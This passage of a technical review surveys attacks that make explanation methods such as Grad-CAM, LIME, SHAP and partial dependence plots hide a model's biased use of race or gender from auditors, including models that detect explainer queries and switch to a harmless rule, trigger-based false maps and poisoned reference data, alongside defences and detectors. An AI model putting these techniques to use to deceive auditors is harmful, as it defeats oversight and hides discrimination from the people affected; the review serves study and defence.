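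With these estimates, the original and manipulated networks had similar projected maps, and the 42 largely disappeared. Anders and colleagues then let the attacker train against the projected maps directly. On FashionMNIST, the projected maps stayed much further from the target than ordinary maps did, even after the researchers more than doubled the weight on the explanation loss. This test was stronger than most defences receive, although the data were simple and the surface was comparatively easy to estimate.

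The three models in the example use different features, but projection gives the same explanation for all of them, and a better estimate would not change this. If $x_1$ were a lawful criterion and $x_2$ a forbidden one that always matched it, the auditor would see equal credit for both and could not tell which one the model used.

### Whether the model's reasoning has changed

Fine-tuning produces a different model, so the new explanation may be accurate. The attacker may have changed how the model reaches its predictions, in which case the explanation correctly reflects that change.

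Heo and colleagues anticipated the objection and answered it with a removal test. They replaced pixels step by step, starting with those that a map ranked highest, and measured how far the network's output fell. The average fall is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, and a good map gives a large one because it removes what the network needs first. They applied the test to 10,000 images with the original DenseNet121 and the version manipulated by the top-k attack on Grad-CAM:

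| Order of removal | Original network | Manipulated network |
|---|---|---|
| By the original maps | Large fall | Almost identical fall |
| By the manipulated maps | Smaller fall than with random removal | Smaller fall than with random removal |

The manipulated network still depended on the pixels that the original maps had highlighted, but its new maps highlighted pixels that mattered less than randomly chosen ones. The objection therefore fails for this network, and the new explanation is wrong.

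The reply may not extend to other networks or objectives, because it rests on one of each. The top-k objective is also a favourable choice, since it directly suppresses the pixels that a removal test is meant to find. Heo and colleagues report no such curves for the swap, the attack whose false explanations are more specific. Similar averages also don't prove that the networks treat each image alike.

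Which output the test tracks matters too. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, recommend measuring probabilities or accuracy. A classifier first computes a raw score $z_c$ for each class and then converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function. Adding the same quantity $t(x)$ to every score changes nothing:

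$$\frac{e^{z_c + t}}{\sum_i e^{z_i + t}} = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}} .$$

However, the gradient of each score gains the extra term $\nabla t(x)$, which can be anything. A removal test on raw scores would detect $t$ even though it does not affect any decision.

The same identity yields an attack to which the objection does not apply. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, took a pretrained VGG19 and set $t$ to ten times the sum of the activations in the top left corner of its last pooling layer. In their example images, Grad-CAM then highlighted that corner whether the picture showed a football, a maze or a dog. The probabilities are identical for every possible input, so the new maps cannot reflect a change in what the predictions depend on. Computing Grad-CAM from the probabilities instead of the raw scores restored the original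 maps. This remedy works only for this attack, because fine-tuning can also target gradients taken after the softmax.

Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, reached a similar result by editing the network directly. They added one filter to the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, gave it a large constant output and large outgoing weights, and adjusted the next layer's bias to cancel the filter's contribution. Grad-CAM weights each filter by its gradient, so the added filter outweighed the rest and every map became flat. In a second version, every map showed a smiley face. Accuracy on ImageNet was 71.594%, compared with 71.592% for the original network, a difference they attribute to rounding.

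The objection is more persuasive for tabular data. Dimanov and colleagues think their attack more likely flattened the model's response near the data than stopped the model from using the feature. This is possible with a binary feature because a function such as $3x^2 - 2x^3$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, but has zero slope at both ends, so the gradient there does not show the feature's effect. As evidence, they note that their modified networks were more accurate than networks trained with the protected feature held constant.

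But flattening alone should not lower the scores from integrated gradients or SHAP, which compare the output at different values of the feature, yet both scores fell sharply. The partial dependence plots in the same paper also show that the response to the protected feature can change greatly. Some of these networks probably came to rely less on gender itself and more on features that reveal it. In such cases the lower score is partly accurate, and the mistake is to treat it as evidence of fairness.

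In Anders and colleagues' bank example, whether the manipulated explanation gives the model's reasons depends on what one means by a reason. Changing an applicant's income without changing the tax figure would make the score jump, so the large weights describe the model correctly, but no two real applicants differ in that way. Among real applicants, a man scores 1.8 higher than a woman with the same finances, while scores differ by only 0.1 between the lowest and highest incomes. A regulator asking why women are refused needs this comparison among real applicants, but the manipulated explanation shows the effect of changing income while tax stays fixed.

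### Detecting altered weights

Small random changes to an image can reveal that someone has tampered with it, so Heo and colleagues checked whether adding noise to the weights would reveal a manipulated network. They added increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to the weights of the original ResNet50 and of a version with the location attack on LRP. Accuracy declined in much the same way for both, and the false explanations persisted. They conclude that detecting or undoing the attack would not be simple. The experiment rules out one simple test on one network, but it provides little evidence about other tests, such as fine-tuning the suspect network again on clean data.

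Training for robustness did not prevent the attack either. Heo and colleagues trained a ResNet50 to withstand adversarial images and continued that training while they manipulated the network. The location attack on Grad-CAM still succeeded, and the network kept its robustness.

SmoothGrad was harder to manipulate. Heo and colleagues had to give up around 10% of top-5 accuracy to make its maps on VGG19 look convincingly false. But *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) suggests that this resistance is unreliable. Its models, trained to concentrate their gradients in the top left corner, kept their accuracy, but their SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps also became uninterpretable. These models learned the false gradients during training on simpler images, including a variant of MNIST, which may be easier than adding them to an already trained ImageNet network.

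Crude manipulations are easy to spot because the same 42, smiley face or bright frame appears in every map. Viering and colleagues therefore built a version whose maps vary with the image, and another that manipulates the maps only when the input contains a trigger. Both need extra branches in the network, which anyone inspecting its structure could find. Fine-tuning doesn't change the structure, and an auditor would need the original weights to detect it by comparison.

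Recent work has proposed measuring how well explanations resist changes to the weights. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists this resistance as a separate metric and suggests limiting either the change in predictions or the distance between the old and new weights. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes a score called AXE, which rated correct explanations above manipulated ones in every comparison. The manipulated explanations came from Slack and colleagues' models, which switch behaviour on artificial inputs, so the result doesn't show that AXE would detect explanations manipulated by fine-tuning the weights.

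*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, gives a more pessimistic view of audits that rely on explainers. It cites a 2022 proof that fairwashing remains possible even when everyone can see the predictions, as long as the auditor judges the model by after-the-fact explanations instead of inspecting it. However, an attack that preserves the predictions also preserves any gap in approval rates between men and women, so an auditor who can see the predictions and knows each applicant's gender can still measure that gap without an explainer.

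## Models that answer the explainer differently from real cases

A developer can hide a biased rule without disguising it in the weights, by keeping the rule for real cases and adding a harmless one for the explainer's queries, as in the German Credit example. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, compare this with the scandal over diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and made the engine run cleaner. The method relies on the same fact as Anders and colleagues' theorem, that real data do not determine how a model behaves on other inputs.

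### Why explainers query impossible cases

LIME, SHAP and partial dependence plots all change some features without adjusting the others to match, which can produce combinations that never occur in real data. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja give the example of a dataset with the size and price of houses. To explain a prediction for a large house, SHAP keeps the size and takes the price from other rows, so the model's input is often a large house with the price of a small one.

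LIME's queries are even easier to recognise. It adds random noise to each feature separately, so it may query the model about someone aged 34.7 when every real record gives age in whole years. Xin, Hooker and Huang suggest in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* that this partly explains why LIME is easier to fool than SHAP.

SHAP users often replace the reference data with a few cluster centres to save time, and a cluster centre may not be a possible case either. Using real rows would not solve this, because the hybrids would still ignore how features occur together. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2022), which attacks the background sample instead of the model, notes that most methods in the SHAP library break correlations between features in this way.

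### Two rules and a switch

The attack by Slack and colleagues has four parts:

1. The biased model $f$ makes the decisions that the developer wants to hide. In their experiments it used only the protected feature.
2. The harmless model $\psi$ uses only features that an auditor would accept.
3. The detector tells real inputs from artificial ones. The developer perturbs each training row as the explainer would, labels the results as artificial and the originals as real, and trains an ordinary classifier on both. Slack and colleagues used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.
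4. The switch combines the parts into the model that the auditor receives:

$$\tilde{f}(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if the detector classifies } x \text{ as real,} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A model with three features shows how the switch misleads SHAP. The features $r$, $u$ and $z$ each take the value 0 or 1, and $r$ is protected. In every real case $z = r \text{ XOR } u$, so $z$ is 1 when exactly one of $r$ and $u$ is 1. Only four of the eight combinations $(r, u, z)$ therefore occur: (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). The model returns $r$ for these four and $u$ for the other four, so every real decision equals $r$.

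To explain the decision for applicant (1, 1, 0) against the reference row (0, 0, 0), SHAP queries mixtures of the two:

| Kept from the applicant | Query $(r, u, z)$ | Real case? | Model with the switch | Honest model that returns $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0, 0) | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| $r$ | (1, 0, 0) | No | 0 | 1 |
| $u$ | (0, 1, 0) | No | 1 | 0 |
| $r$ and $u$ | (1, 1, 0) | Yes | 1 | 1 |

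Both rows have $z = 0$, so $z$ scores 0. For the model with the switch, adding $r$ changes nothing, whether SHAP adds it before or after $u$:

$$\phi_r = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = 0, \qquad \phi_u = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) = 1 .$$

The honest model gets the opposite result, with 1 for $r$ and 0 for $u$. The two models make the same decision for every real applicant, and their explanations differ only because their outputs for (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) differ.

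The disguise works less well for applicant (1, 0, 1). The model returns 1, as it does for every real applicant with $r = 1$, but $u$ has the same value as in the reference row and so gets no credit. SHAP's scores must add up to the difference of 1 between the predictions for this applicant and the reference row, so $r$ and $z$ receive ½ each, which leaves the protected feature tied for the highest score.

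### How often the protected feature disappeared

Slack and colleagues tested the attack on two datasets besides German Credit. COMPAS covers 6,172 defendants in a Florida county and labels each as at high or low risk of reoffending. Communities and Crime covers 1,994 communities in the United States and labels each by its rate of violent crime. For these two datasets, the harmless model used either one random feature, unrelated to anything else, or the XOR of two such features. They trained on 90% of each dataset and tested on the rest.

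The table gives the share of test cases in which the protected feature lost first place. The last column shows how often the model built to fool SHAP gave the same decision as the biased rule:

| Dataset | Protected feature | LIME, one harmless feature | SHAP, one harmless feature | SHAP, two harmless features | Same decisions (SHAP attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 100% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
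| Communities and Crime | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| German Credit | Gender | 91% | 85% | Not tested | 80% |

When the attack used two harmless features, LIME ranked them first and second in nearly every case. The attack worked less well on SHAP, which Slack and colleagues attribute to the rule that SHAP's scores must add up to a fixed total. The total is split between the two harmless features, so a small score left on race can more easily exceed both of theirs.

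As on German Credit, the models built to fool LIME reproduced every biased decision on the other two datasets, while those built to fool SHAP did not. SHAP's hybrids are harder to detect because many of them keep most of an applicant's values and so resemble real people. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) repeated the attacks and found that the detectors' average accuracy on real and artificial inputs was 99% for LIME's queries and between 71% and 85% for SHAP's. In the repeated experiment, the SHAP attack preserved 97% to 99% of decisions on Communities and Crime, compared with 75% in the original, so the attack does not always lose as much accuracy as it first did.

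Slack and colleagues then varied the detector's quality on COMPAS, measured by its F1 score. This score combines the share of flagged inputs that are artificial with the share of artificial inputs that are flagged, and a perfect detector scores 1. LIME kept ranking race first until the detector was fairly good, but failed almost completely once the F1 score passed 0.8. SHAP began to fail at about 0.45 and worsened gradually, so hiding race from it completely took a very accurate detector. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) obtained nearly identical results with the original code.

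Changing an explainer's settings did not protect against these attacks. The attack on LIME worked equally well when Slack and colleagues changed how quickly an artificial copy's weight falls with distance, or how LIME measures that distance. They designed the attack on SHAP for reference data made of 10 cluster centres, but it also worked with 5 or 15, and it worked better when the reference was a row of zeros. Switching explainers helped more, because models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and models built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME. But a developer who expected an auditor to use both could train the detector on both kinds of query.

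*Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks* (2024) exploits SHAP's averaging instead of using a detector. Rearranging a set of outputs leaves their average unchanged. The paper proves that exact Shapley values are vulnerable to such attacks, although common approximations can sometimes reveal them. Rearranging outputs among people also changes individual predictions, so this attack does not preserve predictions in the sense that Slack and colleagues aim for.

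### Flattening a partial dependence plot

Xin and colleagues report that guidelines for state regulators in the United States call for insurers to explain how each feature of a tree-based pricing model relates to its predictions, and that regulators have suggested partial dependence plots for this purpose. An insurer could hide an unwelcome relationship in these plots by changing the model's predictions for impossible cases.

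Xin and colleagues use a detector and a switch, as Slack and colleagues do, but they calculate the second rule's output from the curve they want. For each value $v$ on the plot, let $\lambda(v)$ be the share of hybrids that the detector flags as artificial, and $\rho(v)$ the original model's average prediction for the others. If the new model returns $\gamma(v)$ for every flagged hybrid, the plot shows $(1-\lambda)\rho + \lambda\gamma$. The attacker sets this equal to the target $t(v)$ and solves for the output:

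$$\gamma(v) = \frac{t(v) - \big(1 - \lambda(v)\big)\,\rho(v)}{\lambda(v)} .$$

Suppose an insurer's model predicts 0.20 claims a year for drivers aged 20, and the insurer wants the plot to show 0.12. If the detector flags 80% of the hybrids, the new model has to return 0.10 for those, which looks normal. If the detector flags only 20%, the model has to return −0.20, and a negative number of claims would reveal the attack. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that the required output can fall outside the plausible range.

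Suppose the four real cases for the model with features $r$, $u$ and $z$ are equally common. Half the hybrids at each value of $r$ are then impossible, and by the formula, the curve is flat at ½ only if the model outputs 0 for impossible cases with $r = 1$ and 1 for those with $r = 0$. That model is $u \text{ XOR } z$, which doesn't use $r$. The flat curve correctly shows that the model ignores $r$, but its decision still equals $r$ in every real case because $u$ and $z$ together determine $r$ there.

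In real data the dependence between features is looser, so some hybrids are possible. For example, raising someone's age from 40 to 41 usually gives a plausible person. Xin and colleagues therefore trained the detector with artificial rows instead of the plot's own queries. They generated 30 to 100 of these for each real row by drawing each feature independently from the values in the data. Every value in the artificial rows also occurs in a real case, so the detector has to learn which combinations are implausible and cannot rely on giveaways such as fractional ages. To falsify several plots with one model, they added a second classifier that identifies which feature the explainer has overwritten.

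They tested the attack on three datasets:

- **French car insurance.** The original model predicted the number of claims from 14 features of 99,918 policies. The attack targeted the driver's age, whose correlation with years of holding a licence was 0.92, and the value of the vehicle.
- **COMPAS.** The original model predicted whether someone would reoffend within two years. Its plots showed lower risks for older people and for people of Asian or Native American descent. No other feature had a correlation with age stronger than 0.58 in absolute value.
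- **Simulated data.** The outcome was the sum of the first five of six features plus noise, and each pair of features had a correlation of only 0.3. The attack aimed to hide the first feature and to show a strong effect for the sixth, which had none.

On the two real datasets, the manipulated plots for held-out data were close to the flat line that Xin and colleagues chose. A stricter detector kept more of the original predictions but generally moved the plots less. In the simulation, the model kept the original prediction for 92% of held-out cases on average. The two plots followed their targets, with some visible bending because the detector worked poorly when a feature was close to its average. Many weak correlations were enough for the attack in the simulation, which matters for auditors who check a table of correlations first, as Xin and colleagues recommend.

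A partial dependence plot averages one curve for each row of data, and those individual curves can expose the attack. On COMPAS, the curves for age looked abnormal after the attack because the compensating outputs were extreme. An auditor has to plot every curve, since the 10th and 90th percentiles looked much less suspicious. Xin and colleagues say an attacker may be able to make the curves less conspicuous. For $u \text{ XOR } z$, every individual curve is flat as well.

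### Making the queries resemble real cases

A switch is useless if the detector cannot recognise the explainer's queries. Baniecki and Biecek call this kind of defence focused sampling.

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues proposed Neighbourhood SHAP, which compares the explained case with similar reference cases instead of the whole population. Combining the features of two similar people is likely to produce a believable hybrid. Carmichael and Scheirer report that the method weakens Slack and colleagues' attack, but they consider it unclear how its explanations compare in quality with ordinary SHAP's and whether the method keeps SHAP's mathematical properties. It also explains a prediction only relative to similar cases. If it compares a loan applicant only with others of similar income, it will attribute little of the prediction to income, even if income largely determines who gets a loan.

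Neighbourhood SHAP depends on the data containing close enough neighbours. In the example with $r$, $u$ and $z$, any two different real cases differ in exactly two features. A hybrid that takes only one of those two features from the reference row is always impossible, so the attack would still work.

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja trained generators to produce artificial cases that resemble the data. They tried three kinds: a neural network that compresses and reconstructs cases, a network of bell-shaped functions, and a set of random decision trees. Their version of LIME queries the model with complete generated cases, while their version of SHAP mixes generated cases with the case being explained. They also let the attacker train the detector with the same generators, which is a harder test of their methods than an attacker who expects ordinary queries.

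The decision trees worked best overall. Both they and the bell-shaped functions made LIME much more resistant on COMPAS and German Credit, but neither helped much on Communities and Crime. Many of that dataset's features are shares of the population that must add up to 100%. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suspect that the generators failed to capture these strict relationships while the detector learned them. The neural network made LIME easier to fool than before, which they blame on a poor choice of settings. The modified SHAP improved less than the modified LIME because it still built hybrids.

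Generated cases also change the explanations of models that contain no attack. The difference was negligible for SHAP but considerable for LIME, so an auditor cannot assume that the modified LIME will give the same explanations as the original. The auditor also needs representative data to train the generator, and Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja want the law to require access to the training data of sensitive models.

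IME, an older method that estimates Shapley values by direct sampling, resisted the attack well without any generator. It is slower than SHAP because it does not fit a simple model to the model's outputs. In preliminary tests, the tree generator reduced the number of samples IME needed by 30% to 50%.

CLIME, a variant of LIME, uses rules from a human expert to define which cases are plausible. Carmichael and Scheirer credit it with weakening the attack, but it works only with discrete data and needs a set of rules for each dataset.

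### How credit spreads among dependent features

Instead of improving the hybrids, an auditor can change the quantity that SHAP computes. The usual payoff $v(S)$ fills in absent features without regard to the values it has kept. Sarpong and Commey contrast this with the conditional payoff

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big],$$

which is the average prediction over cases that share the applicant's values for the features in $S$. The two payoffs agree only when the features are independent. If the auditor calculates the conditional payoff exactly, every prediction in it comes from a possible case, so the switch never operates.

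For applicant (1, 1, 0), with the four real cases equally common, the way SHAP fills in absent features has a large effect on the scores for $(r, u, z)$:

| How SHAP fills in absent features | Model with the switch | Honest model that returns $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| From the row (0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| From all four real rows | (⅛, ⅜, 0) | (½, 0, 0) |
| Conditionally on the features it keeps | (⅓, 1/12, 1/12) | (⅓, 1/12, 1/12) |
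| From knockoffs | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The conditional version defeats the attack and puts $r$ first for both models. But it also gives credit to $u$ and $z$, which the honest model never uses. Together they reveal $r$, so knowing both changes the expected prediction. A bank whose model ignored postcodes could find postcodes in its explanation because they are correlated with income.

These averages are hard to calculate. With 20 features there are about a million subsets, and for most of them, few or no cases in the data match the applicant on every feature in the subset. The auditor therefore has to estimate the averages with another model, and that model's errors affect the explanation.

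Knockoffs are artificial copies of features that statisticians introduced to decide which variables matter in a large dataset. Swapping any of the real features for their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution unchanged. A hybrid of a case and its knockoff therefore looks like a real case, which is why Blesch and colleagues proposed knockoffs as a defence. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) argues that knockoffs do not limit the problem in most realistic situations, because they have the required properties only under certain conditions.

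Even perfect knockoffs can give uninformative scores when features depend strongly on one another. If $u = 1$ and $z = 0$, $r$ must be 1, so its knockoff must also be 1. The same holds for $u$ and $z$. The knockoff of (1, 1, 0) is therefore an exact copy, so all the queries are the same and each feature scores 0 whichever model the auditor is examining. When the features depend less on one another, the knockoffs can differ more from the originals and the scores become informative.

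These results point to a dilemma for the auditor, because an explainer that tests the model on inputs unlike the real data gives the developer an opportunity to cheat, while one that stays on the data has the same limit as Anders and colleagues' projection and cannot distinguish $r$ from $u \text{ XOR } z$. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* claims more broadly that explainers applied after training can never certify that a model's reasoning is fair. The example doesn't support a claim that broad, because it concerns a protected feature that the other features fully determine. Even in that case, the model's real decisions follow $r$, which may be what counts for many legal purposes.

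### Checking the answers for anomalies

Carmichael and Scheirer keep LIME and SHAP as they are and look for the switch itself. They assume that the auditor can query the model but sees only its final decisions, and has a separate sample of real cases. Their detector finds the real cases nearest to each query and checks whether the model's answer fits the decisions it gave there:

$$s = \frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}} + d_{\text{same}}} .$$

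$d_{\text{same}}$ is a typical distance to neighbours that received the same decision as the query, and $d_{\text{other}}$ is a typical distance to those that received the opposite decision. If the model approves an artificial applicant whose approved neighbours are at a distance of 4 and whose refused neighbours are at a distance of 1, the score is 0.2. A low score means the answer is inconsistent with decisions on nearby real cases.

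To judge a model as a whole, the auditor compares the scores of the explainer's queries with those of real cases. The larger the difference, the more the model's behaviour changes on artificial inputs. Carmichael and Scheirer measured it for honest models and for models using Slack and colleagues' attack:

| Dataset | LIME, honest | LIME, attacked | SHAP, honest | SHAP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
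| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20–0.25 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12–0.13 |

For SHAP, any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 separates the honest models from the attacked ones. The range for LIME is only 0.11 to 0.12, because LIME's queries are so far from the data that even an honest model's answers look unusual. Carmichael and Scheirer found these ranges after seeing all the results, but an auditor has to choose a threshold in advance.

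The auditor can also use these scores to repair an explanation, by discarding queries with very low scores and generating new ones until there are enough. One measure of repair is how well the explanation ranks the features that the model really uses. In the COMPAS test of LIME with two harmless features, the attack lowered this measure from 0.31 to 0.10, and discarding the low-scoring queries restored it to 0.31.

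The main drawback is the number of extra queries, because every replacement needs another answer from the model. Carmichael and Scheirer needed about 1,000 artificial copies per case for consistent detection. The sample of real cases can be fairly small, since using only 10% of the COMPAS data hardly affected the detector. Discarding queries could also make the explanation less accurate. A model that hasn't been manipulated may treat an unusual combination of features very differently from similar ones, and the repaired explanation would leave that out. An attacker who knew about the check could choose a harmless rule that usually agrees with nearby real decisions, although such a rule would probably conceal less.

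Chauhan and colleagues propose a defence that needs less computation and multiplies each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. They hoped to combine LIME's resistance to weak detectors with SHAP's gradual decline against strong ones. On COMPAS, the product identified race in more than 80% of cases until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, after which the rate fell gradually. They tested it only against detectors built for LIME or SHAP alone, and acknowledge that a fair comparison needs a detector built for the combination.

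Multiplying the LIME and SHAP scores also hides disagreements that a better detector could use, because a zero from one method erases the other's score. In an example from Slack and colleagues, the attack changed LIME's score for race from −0.42 to 0.0. The product is then zero whatever SHAP's score for race is, so an auditor would do better to look at the two explanations separately and investigate why they disagree.

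## Altering the data behind partial dependence plots and SHAP

Whoever supplies the reference data for a partial dependence plot or for SHAP can change the explanation without changing the model. The insurer flattened its plot by changing the model's predictions for impossible drivers, but it could instead have kept the original model and sent the regulator a different dataset of drivers.

### How the data bend a curve

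Take the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ and suppose that $x_2$ is either 1 or −1. At the value $z$, the partial dependence on $x_1$ is

$$\widehat{PD}_1(X, z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z\,x_{i2} = z\,\bar{x}_2 .$$

The curve is a straight line whose slope is the mean of $x_2$, so the mixture of rows decides its direction:

| Share of rows with $x_2 = 1$ | Mean of $x_2$ | Partial dependence on $x_1$ |
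|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.5 | Rises |
| 50% | 0 | Flat |
| 25% | −0.5 | Falls |

The attacker can produce any of these curves just by choosing how many rows of each kind to include, without inventing any.

The same trick fails for $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2$. The partial dependence is $z + \bar{x}_2$, so changing the mean of $x_2$ moves the line up or down, but its slope is always 1. Similarly, for any model of the form $a(x_c) + b(\text{other features})$, the curve for feature $c$ is $a(z)$ plus a constant. The attacker can change the curve's shape only if the model contains an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another.

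All three curves for $x_1 x_2$ correctly describe the model's average behaviour in some population. The claim that the supplied rows represent the population the auditor cares about is false.

### Searching for a poisoned dataset

With many features and a complex model, nobody can work out the right mixture by hand. In their work on partial dependence, Baniecki and colleagues treat the whole dataset as the quantity to optimise. Let $X$ be the original data, $\tilde{X}$ the altered data and $Z$ the set of points at which the explainer draws the curve. A targeted attack brings the curve close to a chosen curve $T$ by minimising

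$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}(\tilde{X}) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z \in Z}\big(\widehat{PD}_c(\tilde{X}, z) - T(z)\big)^2 .$$

The untargeted version, which they call a robustness check, only moves the curve as far as possible from the original:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{check}}(\tilde{X}) = -\frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z \in Z}\big(\overline{PD}_c(\tilde{X}, z) - \overline{PD}_c(X, z)\big)^2 .$$

The bar marks a centred curve, which is the curve minus its average height. Without centring, the search tends to shift the whole curve up or down without changing its shape much. In the model $x_1 + x_2$, for example, an attacker could make the uncentred distance for $x_1$ large just by raising $x_2$, but the centred distance is always zero.

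Neither attack changes the explained feature's column, since the explainer would overwrite any changes. If that feature is age, an auditor who checks the recorded ages will see nothing unusual.

One of the two search methods is a genetic algorithm, which needs only the model's predictions:

1. Make a population of copies of the dataset and add random noise to each.
2. Create new datasets by crossover. Each child takes some columns from one parent and the rest from another.
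3. Mutate the datasets by adding Gaussian noise, scaled to each column's standard deviation. The attacker can keep chosen columns fixed and redraw any value that leaves the column's original range.
4. Compute the partial dependence and the loss for every dataset.
5. Select datasets for the next round, favouring those with a lower loss and always keeping the best few. Return to step 2.

Baniecki and colleagues also considered exchanging rows in the crossover but decided that this could change the data too drastically. The algorithm isn't specific to partial dependence, so an attacker could substitute another explainer that averages over a dataset.

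The other method uses gradients and requires a model whose output is differentiable in its inputs, such as a neural network. For the value in row $i$ and column $j$, the derivative of the targeted loss is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}}{\partial \tilde{X}_{ij}} = \frac{2}{N|Z|}\sum_{z \in Z}\big(\widehat{PD}_c(\tilde{X}, z) - T(z)\big)\,\frac{\partial f\big(\tilde{X}_i^{c|=z}\big)}{\partial \tilde{X}_{ij}} .$$

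Each point on the curve contributes its distance from the target, multiplied by how strongly that row's prediction responds to the value. In the model $x_1 x_2$, the response to $x_2$ is $z$, so raising $x_2$ in any row increases the curve's slope.

### Which models are easy to manipulate

Baniecki and colleagues tested the attacks on two tasks. The first, *friedman*, is a simulated regression problem with independent features between 0 and 1 and the outcome

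$$y = 10\sin(\pi x_1 x_2) + 20(x_3 - 0.5)^2 + 10x_4 + 5x_5 .$$

They attacked the curve for $x_1$. Only $x_2$ interacts with $x_1$ in this formula, but changing $x_2$ is enough to change the curve's shape considerably. Even with a perfect model of the data, the curve would be flat if every row had $x_2 = 0$, would rise all the way if every row had $x_2 = 0.5$, and would rise to a peak and fall back if every row had $x_2 = 1$.

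The second task, *heart*, is to predict heart disease from patient records with five continuous and eight categorical variables. The attack targeted the curve for age and kept the categorical variables fixed.

The gradient attack distorted the curves of neural networks in both tasks and could change whether a curve rose or fell. Larger networks were easier to manipulate. When the attack had no target, repeated runs tended to end at one of two opposite curves, so the paper recommends running the untargeted attack several times when using it to test stability.

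To compare other kinds of model, the researchers ran the untargeted genetic attack six times on each. Neural networks, support vector machines and deep decision trees gave the least stable curves. Gradient boosting is a tree ensemble that adds trees one after another to correct earlier errors. On *heart*, the average distance between its original and altered curves grew from 1 with 10 trees to 321 with 320 trees, while in random forests, another tree ensemble, it fell from 62 to 13.

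The paper concludes that complexity makes explanations more vulnerable. It also says that models with low variance, which change little when trained on different data, resist the attack. The second claim fits the results better, since a forest of 320 trees is not simpler than one of 10. Averaging more trees does lower a forest's variance, while adding trees to a boosted model can make it fit noise in the training data more closely.

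The distances are also smaller than they look. The paper multiplies those for *heart* by a million, so 321 means a mean squared difference of 0.000321, or a typical shift of about 0.018. If the model returns probabilities, that is less than two percentage points. A shift of this size can reverse the slope of a nearly flat curve but not a steep one.

Useless features give the attacker more to work with. In a further test on neural networks, Baniecki and colleagues added columns of random noise to the data before training. These are the average distances over 30 runs, which one can compare within a task but not between the two:

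| Layers × units per layer | *friedman* | With 8 noise columns | *heart* | With 8 noise columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 8 | 25 | 71 | 11 | 16 |
| 2 × 32 | 100 | 204 | 32 | 125 |
| 3 × 32 | 98 | 176 | 41 | 227 |
| 1 × 128 | 54 | 39 | 6 | 25 |
| 3 × 128 | 97 | 156 | 134 | 311 |

A network that has fitted noise probably contains spurious interactions, and each extra column gives the attacker more data to alter. The wide single-layer network was an exception to the increase on *friedman*, where it became slightly harder to manipulate. The figure of 311 also varied a great deal between runs.

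### An audit of a heart-attack model

The paper illustrates the threat with a support vector machine that predicts heart attacks. The attacker made the curve for age either rise or fall by altering two other columns, resting blood pressure and maximum heart rate. The attacker left age and the remaining ten columns unchanged.

In a second scenario, an auditor believes the model should not use a patient's sex, although sex may be a useful predictor. The developer alters three other columns so that the plot shows about 0.5 for both sexes. Someone who wanted to discredit the model could instead alter the data so that the plot shows about 0.7 for one outcome and makes the model look unfair. When the dataset is unknown, an auditor should therefore distrust a plot that suggests unfairness as much as one that suggests fairness.

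Baniecki and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1, to measure how much the data had changed. Averaged over the variables, the distance was 0.027 for the rising age curve and 0.021 for the falling one. It was 0.026 for hiding the role of sex and 0.023 for exaggerating it. They describe such a change as seemingly insignificant.

But most of the columns did not change, which may pull the average down. If the average covers all 13 columns, the two altered columns in the age example moved by about 0.14 to 0.18 each, and the three in the other example by about 0.10 to 0.11. An auditor who compared each column with trustworthy data would be more likely to notice the changes than the averages suggest.

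Baniecki and colleagues assume that the auditor never sees the original dataset, and they name this as a limitation. They leave open how easily someone could detect the change, and suggest adding a penalty to the loss for large changes in the data. The attack described so far has no such penalty and isn't designed to evade a test.

### Choosing real rows to mislead SHAP

Baniecki and Biecek (2022), in *Manipulating SHAP via Adversarial Data Perturbations (Student Abstract)*, used a method that works for any model to manipulate SHAP scores by perturbing tabular data from healthcare and finance. But perturbed rows can look odd. In *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues ran an attack based on a genetic algorithm against an auditor who tests the supplied data. On two of their four datasets, the test soon detected the manipulation. On census data, the auditor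 detected it less often, but the attack reduced the protected feature's score by at most about 15%, even after two and a half hours of computation.

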